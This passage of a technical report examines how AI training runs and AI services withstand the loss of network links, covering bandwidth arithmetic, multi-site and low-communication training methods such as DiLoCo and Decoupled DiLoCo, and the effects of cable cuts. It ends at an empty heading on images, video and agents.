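A training run on one campus keeps most of its traffic inside the site, and most of what it needs from outside is small or can arrive before the run starts. A campus that loses every data link can therefore keep training if its operator has prepared. A run spread over several campuses is more exposed because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data every few seconds.

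### What crosses a campus's boundary

The training data is usually the biggest delivery. AI companies measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and take up about 4 bytes each. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, describes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as the largest model with known training details. It has 2 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens. That much text is roughly 120 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. A truck that delivers the drives in ten hours moves data at an average of 27 gigabits per second.

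The finished model is much smaller, at 4 terabytes for a model with 2 trillion parameters stored at 2 bytes each. Backups made during training, called checkpoints, are larger because they also hold extra numbers that the training method keeps for each parameter. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes 12 bytes per parameter for a checkpoint, which makes 24 terabytes for this model.

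Monitoring produces relatively little data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta tool that looks for faulty GPUs, the chips most used for AI. The tool typically holds less than 1 megabyte of data per GPU, or under 100 gigabytes for 100,000 GPUs.

The table shows how long it would take to send each item over a single 1-gigabit-per-second link, about the speed of a good home connection. The software size is a rough assumption.

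| What crosses the boundary | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | When the run needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 120 terabytes | 11 days | Before it starts |
| Code and other software | 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | Before it starts, with small updates later |
| Commands from staff and AI agents | Kilobytes at a time | Almost none | Throughout |
| Full monitoring data for 100,000 GPUs | Up to 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | When something goes wrong |
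| One checkpoint | 24 terabytes | 53 hours | Whenever the company wants a copy elsewhere |
| Finished model | 4 terabytes | 9 hours | At the end |

A campus could even receive its training text during the run. Sending 120 terabytes evenly over 100 days takes 111 megabits per second, less than half the satellite capacity that the Tongan telecom company had after the 2022 eruption.

Images, audio and video take up far more storage than text. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of AI sites with exabytes of storage. One exabyte is a million terabytes and would take two and a half years to send at 100 gigabits per second. Not all of that storage holds training data for one model, but a company that trains on a lot of video has good reason to copy its data to the site long before the run begins. A cut during the copying could delay the start of the run.

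### Preparing a campus for isolation

If a campus loses every data link, staff and spare parts can still arrive by road, and someone can still carry a checkpoint out on a drive. The operator mainly has to keep everything the run needs from minute to minute on site.

The software that starts and manages training jobs can run far from the GPUs. In a small test, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software group, used machines in Frankfurt to control GPUs in Quebec and Atlanta (*Breaking the single datacenter assumption*, 2026). No training data had to cross the Atlantic, but the commands did, so losing the ocean cables could have left the operators unable to start or repair a job. Google coordinates all the chips in a training run from a single program, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that model family. An isolated campus could use this design only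 if the program ran on the campus. The campus would also need its own systems for checking passwords and local copies of any software that its machines download when they restart.

Failures force large training runs to restart often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. In a basic setup, Meta's system then returns all the job's GPUs to the company's private cloud and requests a new set. If the service that assigns GPUs is in another city, a run on a campus that has lost its outside connections may not be able to restart after its first failure. Keeping spare machines ready inside the job avoids that request.

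Software handles most failures automatically, but some need people. In a smaller job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 of the interruptions came from numerical errors, and staff took between several hours and several days each time to trace them to seven faulty machines. An isolated campus needs people on site who can do this work and have permission to make decisions, since managers may be hard to reach.

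Engineers elsewhere could follow the run's basic health over almost any surviving link. During the training of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's staff spent much of their time watching graphs of the model's errors, according to an interview quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Sending a thousand such measurements of 4 bytes each every 20 seconds takes only 200 bytes per second, which one satellite phone could carry.

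Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, can need more from outside. If the tasks involve searching the live web or using software hosted elsewhere, that part of the training stops when the links go down. Operators can avoid this with local copies, though a copy of the web is never complete. Agents that help run the job also stop working if their model runs at another site.

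Even a well-prepared campus is less protected against losing training progress while it is isolated. Epoch AI estimates that the best interval between checkpoints while training Meta's Llama 3.1 was about four minutes. Checkpoints stored on the campus can guard against broken chips, but not against a fire or flood that destroys the whole site. If a truck takes away one checkpoint a day, such a disaster could erase up to a day of training, plus the time the truck was on the road.

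### How much fits on one campus

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data center, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site above it, at about 1,037 megawatts. About four-fifths of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the two sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still ranks Colossus 2 first in computing capacity.

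Epoch AI projects that this capacity will be equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. The H100 is an older NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s in 54 days. A campus with 67 times as much computing power could repeat the job in less than a day if it used its chips as efficiently, though that is optimistic for so many chips.

Future runs may still fit on one campus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the largest training run two years after its publication could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, well above what any site has today. But the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI projects that two campuses will pass 3 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Companies often divide a large site among many jobs, however, so they may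 not use either campus for a single training run.

Epoch AI argues that companies will probably prefer one campus if they have the choice, because links between sites can fail and permits for fiber across several states are complicated. A single campus is also better suited to any future training method that needs more communication. The main reason to spread out is that few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to one customer, but many can supply a few hundred megawatts.

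### Training one model at several sites

Sites usually share a training run through data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of a batch, the set of training examples used in one step. From its examples, the site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. The sites add their gradients together, and each uses the total to update its own copy. This keeps the copies identical, and the next step can begin.

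In synchronous training, no site can start the next step until it has the combined gradient. In Microsoft's account, its senior engineer Mark Russinovich explains that a slow part anywhere leaves the other GPUs idle until it finishes.

Chips within a site can also divide the work through tensor parallelism, in which several chips share a single multiplication and so have to exchange results many times within each step. Companies keep this traffic inside one site. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the model to different groups of chips, and each group passes its intermediate results to the next. It can work over longer distances, but it often sends more messages per step than data parallelism.

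The size of a gradient exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on the amount of training data. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters has a gradient of 32 terabits. A link of 32 terabits per second can send that gradient in one second, which is a twentieth of a training step if each step takes about 20 seconds, as in Salpekar and colleagues' work at Meta. Such a link would use about a seventh of the potential capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

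### The Epoch AI design: 23 sites and 4,800 km

Epoch AI analyzed whether a much larger run could be split across the eastern United States. Its hypothetical network has 23 data centers near existing gas power plants, joined by a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fiber. The data centers would together use 10 gigawatts to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens.

With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish the computing in 100 days, the sites have 4.8 seconds for each one. They then exchange gradients around the ring, splitting them into pieces that travel in both directions at once. Each link carries roughly one full gradient each way, and the exchange takes:

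exchange time = propagation delay + (bits sent ÷ bandwidth)

Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km around the ring. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits. Sending it over links of 6 petabits per second takes 192 milliseconds. The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds in total, which adds 4.5 percent to the computing time.

This assumes that the chips do nothing during the exchange. In practice, they can start sending the gradient for one layer of the model while still calculating it for others, so the real delay would probably be smaller.

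Damage to the fiber would reduce the bandwidth. The next table applies the same formula to links with less bandwidth, assuming that the slowest link in the ring limits the speed of all 23 sites.

| Bandwidth left on the slowest link | Exchange | Computing plus exchange | Added to 100 days of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 petabits per second | 0.22 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 4.5 days |
| Half | 0.41 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 8.5 days |
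| One tenth | 1.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 40 days |
| One hundredth | 19 seconds | 24 seconds | 400 days |

Losing half the bandwidth would slow the run by only about 4 percent. With a tenth of the bandwidth left, the sites would still spend most of their time computing. With a hundredth left, each step would take almost five times as long, and it would make little sense to continue for long.

The last column applies only if the damage lasts for the whole run, but crews usually repair land fiber within hours or days. In two days at one hundredth of the bandwidth, a run would lose about 1.6 days of progress, and if it stopped completely it would lose both days. Training runs lose comparable amounts of time for ordinary reasons. Google's chips spent 93.4 percent of the Gemini 2.5 run computing, according to *Gemini 2.5*. In a 100-day run, the other 6.6 percent would be more than six days.

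One complete break might not stop the Epoch AI run. The sites form a ring, so data could still reach every site by traveling the other way, if the software could rearrange the exchange. A second break elsewhere in the ring would cause a network partition, splitting the working data centers into two groups that could not combine their gradients. The companies' other fiber might reconnect them, but probably at much lower bandwidth. A backup link with the full potential capacity of MAREA, 224 terabits per second, would have less than a twenty-fifth of the original bandwidth. Steps would then take about 10 seconds, so the run would continue at half speed.

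### How far to trust the calculation

The batch size is the least certain part of the design. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on much smaller runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch were a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, the sites would have to exchange gradients after every 0.48 seconds of computing. An exchange of 0.22 seconds would then make the run 45 percent longer even with all the fiber intact, and losing bandwidth would slow it far more.

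Distance matters much less than bandwidth in this design. A detour that doubled the ring to 9,600 km would add only 24 milliseconds to each step. But *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), from the fiber manufacturer Corning, points out that fiber delay becomes more important as links get faster. If the links carried 12 petabits per second instead of 6, the share of exchange time due to distance would rise from 11 to 20 percent.

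Delay also matters more if the sites exchange data many times per step. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a case with Meta's training software. Each step had 62 exchanges, each passing small pieces of data around a ring of 1,024 GPUs. A delay of 1 millisecond between buildings, roughly that of 200 km of fiber, made steps much longer because it recurred at every stage of every exchange. Epoch AI's sites instead combine their results locally and then exchange them once. A detour after a cable cut could therefore be harmless to one run and serious for another, depending on how engineers arranged the work.

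Epoch AI estimates that the fiber cable and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. *GeoPipe* (2025), a proposal for training over shared networks, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical because they are expensive and use bandwidth inefficiently. Both views can be right, because a company that spends $90 billion on data centers can afford its own fiber, while one that rents a few thousand GPUs usually can't. According to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026), cloud companies' job schedulers typically keep each training job in one region to avoid long-distance traffic.

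### Runs that have used several sites

Google was training across data centers by 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes training the Ultra model synchronously on groups of 4,096 chips in several data centers, with data parallelism between the groups. For Gemini 2.5, Google used groups of 8,960 newer chips, again in several data centers. If some chips failed, the rest resumed after tens of seconds and ran at about 97 percent of full speed while the failed group recovered. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the share of useful time was 97 percent in the first Gemini run and 93 percent in the larger 2.5 run.

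Google did not give the distances. Epoch AI suspects that the chips for Gemini 2.5 were in two to four buildings close together. If so, the run shows that synchronous training works across separate buildings, but it is little evidence of whether it works over links of a thousand kilometers.

OpenAI needed more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. In the interview Lockwood quotes, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said no single cluster had enough computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* also refers to Microsoft supercomputers in the plural. Neither statement gives the clusters' locations, and two clusters can be on the same campus.

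In the clearest long-distance result, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center and then with the GPUs split equally between two US sites about 1,000 km apart. The split run reached more than 96 percent of the single-site speed. Each site added up its own gradients before exchanging the totals with the other, which kept most of the traffic local. The software also sent the data in small portions while the chips continued computing.

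A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the sites. A round trip over 1,000 km of fiber would take only 10 milliseconds, so the cable route was probably about twice as long as the straight-line distance, although equipment may explain part of the delay. The longer route slowed training only slightly. However, NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the chips and distributes the software. The test also used only 3,072 GPUs, a small fraction of what a leading company uses today. The test is good evidence that distance need not slow training much, but weaker evidence about how much bandwidth a run 100 times larger would need.

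Meta has worked at a larger scale over shorter distances. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, then used more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. Li and colleagues report that 11.3 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings, and none of it came from tensor parallelism.

Li and colleagues also measured how much losing bandwidth slowed a smaller training job. They connected two clusters with 48 links, then disabled 32, 40 and finally 44 of them. The model had 40 billion parameters, some of them divided among many "experts", sections that each process only some of the tokens. With four links left, a twelfth of the bandwidth, a training step took less than two and a half times as long as with all 48. The best way to divide the work also changed. In a version with 128 experts, sending intermediate results between the clusters was 49.4 percent faster than exchanging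 gradients, because more experts meant larger gradients.

This supports the general result of the Epoch AI calculation, that training slows much less than bandwidth falls. But the engineers removed the links in an orderly way, whereas a sudden break can interrupt an exchange halfway through. In an ordinary synchronous run, all the GPUs then have to restart from the last checkpoint, which Salpekar and colleagues found takes up to ten minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Meta has since developed a method that lets the unaffected groups continue.

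Microsoft is building for much greater distances. Its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta are the first two in a planned series across the United States, connected by a dedicated fiber network. Microsoft chose distant sites because it could not find enough land and power in one place. Its *Infinite scale* says the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Such figures normally count each strand in a cable separately, so the routes are probably far shorter. The network can carry up to 400 terabits per second, according to a Microsoft executive quoted by Lockwood.

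If all 400 terabits per second were available between two sites, they could exchange the gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters in less than a tenth of a second. The gradient of Epoch AI's model, with 72 trillion parameters, would take about 3 seconds. Microsoft says the network is for training across sites, but neither of its two accounts gives results from a run that used both sites.

Smaller companies can now also buy access to clusters that span more than one data center. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to GPUs in two data centers 83 km apart, joined by 12 strands of fiber so that customers can use them as a single cluster (Lagonsin 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*).

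Some reinforcement learning also runs at two sites. One site updates the model and keeps sending the latest parameters to the other, which uses the model to attempt tasks. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which each GPU at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters during a 68-second step. With better software, one pair of GPUs received them over the long-distance link in 2.5 seconds, and the others copied them locally in less than half a second. Such a run therefore needs less long-distance bandwidth than one that exchanges gradients in every step.

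### Why undersea cuts would miss most of these links

Where companies have disclosed the locations of sites that train one model together, nearly all the fiber between those sites runs over land within one country. Cutting every submarine cable to the United States would not break the links between Microsoft's Fairwater sites or those in the Epoch AI design. An attacker would have to damage fiber on land, where several links may share a trench.

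Training across an ocean is technically possible. With a tenth of the MAREA cable's potential capacity, two sites 6,000 km apart could exchange the gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters in about 1.5 seconds, a modest delay if each training step takes 20 seconds. But a company would need that expensive capacity for weeks or months, and it could avoid the expense by using two sites on the same continent.

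This could change as companies build large AI campuses abroad. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates will have the equivalent of 2 million H100s by January 2028. The site would be large enough to train models by itself. It would need submarine cables or the Gulf's land routes for every training step only if OpenAI combined it with sites elsewhere in one synchronous run.

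## Training methods that keep running when links fail

When a network partition splits a training run, the sites on each side still have working chips. The operator can make every site wait until they can all synchronize the model again, or let each side keep training and merge the versions later. Waiting wastes computing time, but if the sides train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and the merge may not keep all the progress each side made.

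Under the CAP theorem, a database with copies in two places cannot both accept changes everywhere and guarantee that the copies match when the link between them fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, applies this tradeoff to AI training. Synchronous training stops when a link breaks because it requires matching copies of the model. The paper argues for prioritizing continued work instead. Mismatched copies are easier to accept for a model than for a bank account, because training already relies on random samples of data and can tolerate small differences.

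### Checkpoints and restarts

The simplest response to a failure is to stop, load the last checkpoint and start again. The Llama 3.1 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Restarting worked because Meta could replace a faulty chip with a spare, but there is no spare for a severed cable. Standard training software fixes the list of participating chips at the start. If some disappear during an exchange, the others wait until a time limit expires, and then the job ends. Restarting with the same list would fail the same way until the link was restored.

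The operator can instead restart with only the sites on one side of the break. Under data parallelism, each site has a complete copy of the model, so either side can continue if it has a recent checkpoint and its own training data. Elastic training software makes this change automatically, as Google's did when groups of chips failed during the Gemini 2.5 run. The sites on the other side can wait or do other work. They can also restart, but the company would then have two different models.

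This is harder if the sites divide the model's layers among them. *GeoPipe* tested this arrangement with 64 chips in three data centers. If any one center had been lost, the other two would have had to load its layers from a checkpoint before continuing.

### DiLoCo: train alone, then merge

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way for sites to work separately most of the time. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each round has four steps:

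1. Every site starts with the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps, often several hundred, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved, and the sites average these changes.
4. A second update rule applies the average change to the shared model, which every site then uses to start the next round.

For M sites, the calculation for each parameter is:

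average change = (1 ÷ M) × the sum, over all sites, of (old shared value − site's new value)

new shared value = OuterOpt(old shared value, average change)

OuterOpt is the second update rule. In its simplest form, it subtracts the average change from the old value. Suppose a parameter starts at 10.0, and after 500 steps one site has moved it to 9.6 and another to 9.8. The changes of 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.3, so the new shared value is 9.7. DiLoCo normally adds momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves further.

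In the main test, eight groups of chips each trained a copy of a model with 150 million parameters and merged the copies every 500 steps. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, against 15.30 for synchronous training on the same amount of data. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. But the paper describes a single merge at the end of training as inferior, so sites cannot simply train alone for months and then combine their models.

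If each step takes 20 seconds, as in Meta's work on 100,000 GPUs, 500 steps take 2.8 hours. A break that begins and ends between two merges would not delay the run. A break that lasts into the next merge would stop the run there, because the basic method waits for every site.

In the test, the researchers trained the model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps before switching to DiLoCo for the remaining 64,000. A company that normally trains synchronously could in principle make the same switch after losing most of its bandwidth, if its engineers had prepared the software. The switch might not go as smoothly with a model thousands of times larger.

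### Sending the model in fragments

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges, but each one still involves the whole model. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments. With two fragments and a cycle of 100 steps, the sites merge the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The sites keep training while the data travels and send the change to each parameter as a 4-bit number.

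In simulations with models of 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. A run that needs so little bandwidth could survive the loss of nearly all its fiber, as long as one modest link remained.

The method could not keep running for long after a complete cut, because each site still needs a reply from the others within a few steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a recommended limit of five steps, or 100 seconds at 20 seconds per step. In the paper's tests of a five-step delay on models with 1.5 billion parameters, training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another. These tests left out the division into fragments, so they did not cover the full method, but they show how much harm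 late updates can do.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's newer method, Decoupled DiLoCo, doesn't need to wait for every site. It divides the chips into "learners", each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. Learners send their updates to a central synchronizer, which keeps the shared version of the model, instead of to one another. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

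At every step, each learner reports how much data it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due for merging, the synchronizer waits only for a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, which was one in most of the tests. If there is time, it waits a little longer to include slower learners. It then collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, merges the copies and sends out the result. Absent learners are left out of that merge, and the others keep training.

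Learners that have done more work count for more:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Both figures cover the period since the learner last received that fragment. If two learners process the same number of tokens per step, the one that has taken twice as many steps gets twice the weight. A learner that misses a merge can therefore still contribute its work to a later one.

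### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method by simulating chip failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. They then trained real models on far fewer chips, removing part of the computing power whenever a simulated failure occurred. The table shows the share of the system's time that went into useful training.

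| Simulated chips | Data parallelism without elasticity | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Google DeepMind's announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88 percent with 27 percent. Comparing 88 percent with 58 percent is fairer because Google already uses elastic training.

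The researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens while simulating the failure rate of 1.2 million chips. Model quality was similar under the two methods. With eight learners, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 percent on text tests and 58.6 percent on image tests, against 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism. Larger differences appeared after further training on specific skills. Even without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model did worse on a test of general knowledge (18.6 percent against 21.4) and much better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Such mixed results from single runs are not good evidence that either method produces better models.

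Using more learners limits the damage from each failure, but too many can reduce model quality. Sixteen learners raised useful time from 88 to 93 percent at 1.2 million chips, but scores on a model of 2 billion parameters were slightly lower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a similar drawback in the original DiLoCo. It uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power.

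The Google paper's appendix gives the bandwidth, in gigabits per second, that the 5-billion-parameter model would need at eight data centers if each step took one second. These figures also come from a simulation.

| Share of time spent computing | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 183 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
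| 95% | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 391 | 3.8 | 0.94 |

The lowest figure, 0.26 gigabits per second, is about what the Tongan telecom company had by satellite in 2022. Larger models need more. If the required bandwidth is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the step length, a model with 2 trillion parameters and 20-second steps would need about 17 gigabits per second to spend 95 percent of its training time computing with 4-bit updates. Data parallelism would need about 4 terabits per second. A single wavelength on a surviving fiber could carry the 17 gigabits per second.

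Google also ran the method across four US regions. Eight learners trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, at about the same speed as learners in one data center. Data parallelism was more than 10 to 20 times slower over the same links. The researchers call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning such a run would have arranged more bandwidth.

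### A site cut off for a month

The published tests do not cover the case that matters most for cable damage, in which a healthy site keeps training but cannot reach the others for weeks. The simulated failures removed chips, which did no work until they were restored. The quality comparisons also covered only models of up to 9 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

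If a cut splits the network, only the learners still connected to the synchronizer could continue as a group, because all merging goes through it. Suppose a cut separates three of eight learners from the synchronizer. The other five keep merging their work. The three can each keep training, but they cannot merge with one another, even if the links between them are intact. If the cut separates seven of the eight, only one learner still contributes to the shared model.

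An operator could keep a standby synchronizer on each side of the cut. Both sides would then make steady progress, but each on its own version of the shared model. To prevent this, the software could require a majority of learners for every merge, so that at most one side could continue. The smaller side would lose its group progress, and in an even split neither side could merge.

A learner that trained alone for a month would be hard to merge back in. At 20 seconds per step, it would have taken about 130,000 steps, while the others would each have taken about 24 since they last merged any given fragment. If the synchronizer applied the weight formula to all eight learners, the returning one would get more than 99 percent of the total weight, and its version would almost entirely replace the work of the other seven.

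Under this method, a learner that has been disconnected too long copies the current model from a healthy learner and starts from there. This is safe, but it discards whatever the isolated site did in the meantime. Merging the two versions with a more moderate weight might save some of the month's work, but the DiLoCo tests give little reason for confidence, since they went no further than 2,000 steps between merges.

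In Google's design, messages from the synchronizer trigger each learner's checkpoints, and the synchronizer leaves out learners that do not respond. If the isolated site received no messages, it would also need its own checkpoint schedule, or a power failure could erase all its training progress since the cut.

### Training over the public internet

Smaller developers have trained models over much worse connections than a large company would probably have, even after a serious cut. Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters that was trained over 40 days in 2026 on volunteers' machines and a few company machines. The 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a centralized one and produced a model of close to the same quality.

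The Pluralis-8B training run divided its model into seven groups of layers, a method that normally works badly over slow links. In an example from *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training*, chips that exchange data between groups at 200 megabits per second sit idle about 96 percent of the time. Avraham and colleagues reduced this data about a hundredfold and kept each group on several machines, so that work could go around a missing machine. Machines with the same layers also averaged a small part of their parameters from time to time. In smaller tests, quality suffered when fewer than about 85 percent of these machines took part in the averaging, but it recovered once the software removed the failed machines from its list of participants.

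These runs tolerate the steady loss of individual machines well, but a network partition removes many machines at once. Training would stop if every copy of one group of layers were on the other side of the break.

These projects are also small. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading models. Pluralis-8B did not narrow that gap. Training it took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than half of Epoch AI's figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet. Epoch AI expects finding enough chips to be a bigger obstacle to growth than bandwidth.

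### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Generating attempts at the practice tasks takes more than 70 percent of training time, according to *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The sites that do this work don't have to exchange anything with one another. They send their attempts, which are small, to the trainer, the site that updates the model, and need fresh copies of the model in return.

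Those copies used to be the bottleneck. When Jiang and colleagues sent a full model with 1 trillion parameters between two Amazon cloud regions, it took 87.5 minutes. But in the six models they examined, only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of the stored parameters changed in each step. Reinforcement learning makes tiny adjustments, and the 16-bit format holds only two or three significant digits, so most of the adjustments are lost to rounding. Sending only the changed values was 12 to 40 times faster than sending everything, even in tests where 3 to 5 percent had changed.

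Other groups have found similar savings. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 billion to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions on three continents, at speeds within 9 percent of a single data center with a fast network. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports updates more than 100 times smaller in a live test over the public internet.

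The largest documented example is Composer 2, a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the software company Cursor. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), clusters in the United States and Europe generated attempts at practice tasks and downloaded each model update from shared cloud storage, with no direct link to the trainer. The services that generated the attempts and ran the tasks had partial or full outages many times without ending the training job. The report does not say how long the outages lasted or whether damaged links caused any of them.

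A site that generates attempts can keep working through a brief outage by using its last copy of the model. Epoch AI notes that trainers often accept attempts from a version two to five steps old. Attempts from older versions are less valuable, and none can reach the trainer until the link is restored. Meanwhile, the trainer continues with attempts from the other sites. In AuroraRL, each task has a time limit, and the software reassigns the task to another machine if no result arrives in time.

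When a site reconnects, it needs either every update it missed or a complete new copy of the model, because each update fits only the version before it. Fireworks AI, which ran Composer 2's generating clusters, reports in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* that updates average 20.3 gibibytes, compared with 1,024 gibibytes for the full model. After about 50 missed updates, the full copy is the smaller download. It takes around two and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, so a site would catch up quickly even after a month offline.

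Losing the trainer's own connections would be worse. If all the generating sites were elsewhere, the trainer would run out of new attempts and stop. A company could guard against this by keeping enough chips for both jobs on the trainer's campus, although the run would be slower without the other sites.

### What a cut would still cost

Suppose a company trains one model at eight equal sites, a cut isolates some of them for 10 days, and the company discards the isolated sites' work. The table shows the loss, in days of training at full strength, for a run that waits and for one that continues at the sites that can still reach the synchronizer.

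| Isolated sites | Lost if every site waits | Lost if the connected sites continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 1.25 days |
| 2 | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 4 | 10 days | 5 days |
| 7 | 10 days | 8.75 days |

Most of the saving comes from not waiting. Elastic data parallelism can also avoid waiting if the remaining sites have enough bandwidth. Decoupled DiLoCo saves more when damage leaves a low-bandwidth connection, because all eight sites could then continue at nearly full speed and the cut might have almost no effect on the training run.

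An attacker would therefore have to isolate sites completely, and keep them isolated, to have much effect on a run that used such a method. Surviving fiber, a leased backup line or, for a small model, even a satellite link could keep the run going. For the largest models this is still a projection from tests on much smaller ones, and operators would have to set up the method in advance. A synchronous run with no fallback would stop at the first complete partition and stay stopped until its engineers restarted it on one side or a repair crew restored the link.

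## AI services when users and data centers are cut off from each other

A prepared campus can keep training without its outside connections, but an AI service stops reaching its customers within seconds of a complete cut.

Damaged cables can disrupt an AI service in three ways. Users abroad may be unable to reach the model. A data center may lose access to systems it needs in another region, such as the one that checks passwords. Or the model may still run but be unable to retrieve documents it needs because they are stored on the other side of the break.

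### How much bandwidth text needs

Suppose a million people are receiving answers at the same moment, at 100 tokens per second each and 4 bytes per token:

1,000,000 streams × 100 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 3.2 gigabits per second

Real services send much more than the bare text because they usually put each token, or a few at a time, in a separate message with its own labels and formatting. At 200 bytes per token, the million streams need 160 gigabits per second. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports tests for 3GPP, the group that writes mobile network standards. Streamed answers took 398 to 440 bytes per token, which would raise the total to between 320 and 350 gigabits per second.

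Even that is less than 0.2 percent of the MAREA cable's potential capacity, and less than 5 percent of the capacity of the smallest link in the hypothetical five-link region. The Tongan company's 250 megabits of satellite capacity could have carried about 1,600 such streams at 200 bytes per token, or 78,000 if the provider had sent only the text.

A company would run out of chips long before it filled a large cable with text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 128 H100s output about 17 kilobytes of tokens per second, or 8,000 tokens at 17 bits each. At that rate, a million streams of 100 tokens per second would need 1.6 million H100s, more than the largest data center has today.

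Losing most of a region's bandwidth therefore need not stop its chatbots, as long as operators give their traffic priority on the remaining links.

### Images, video and agents

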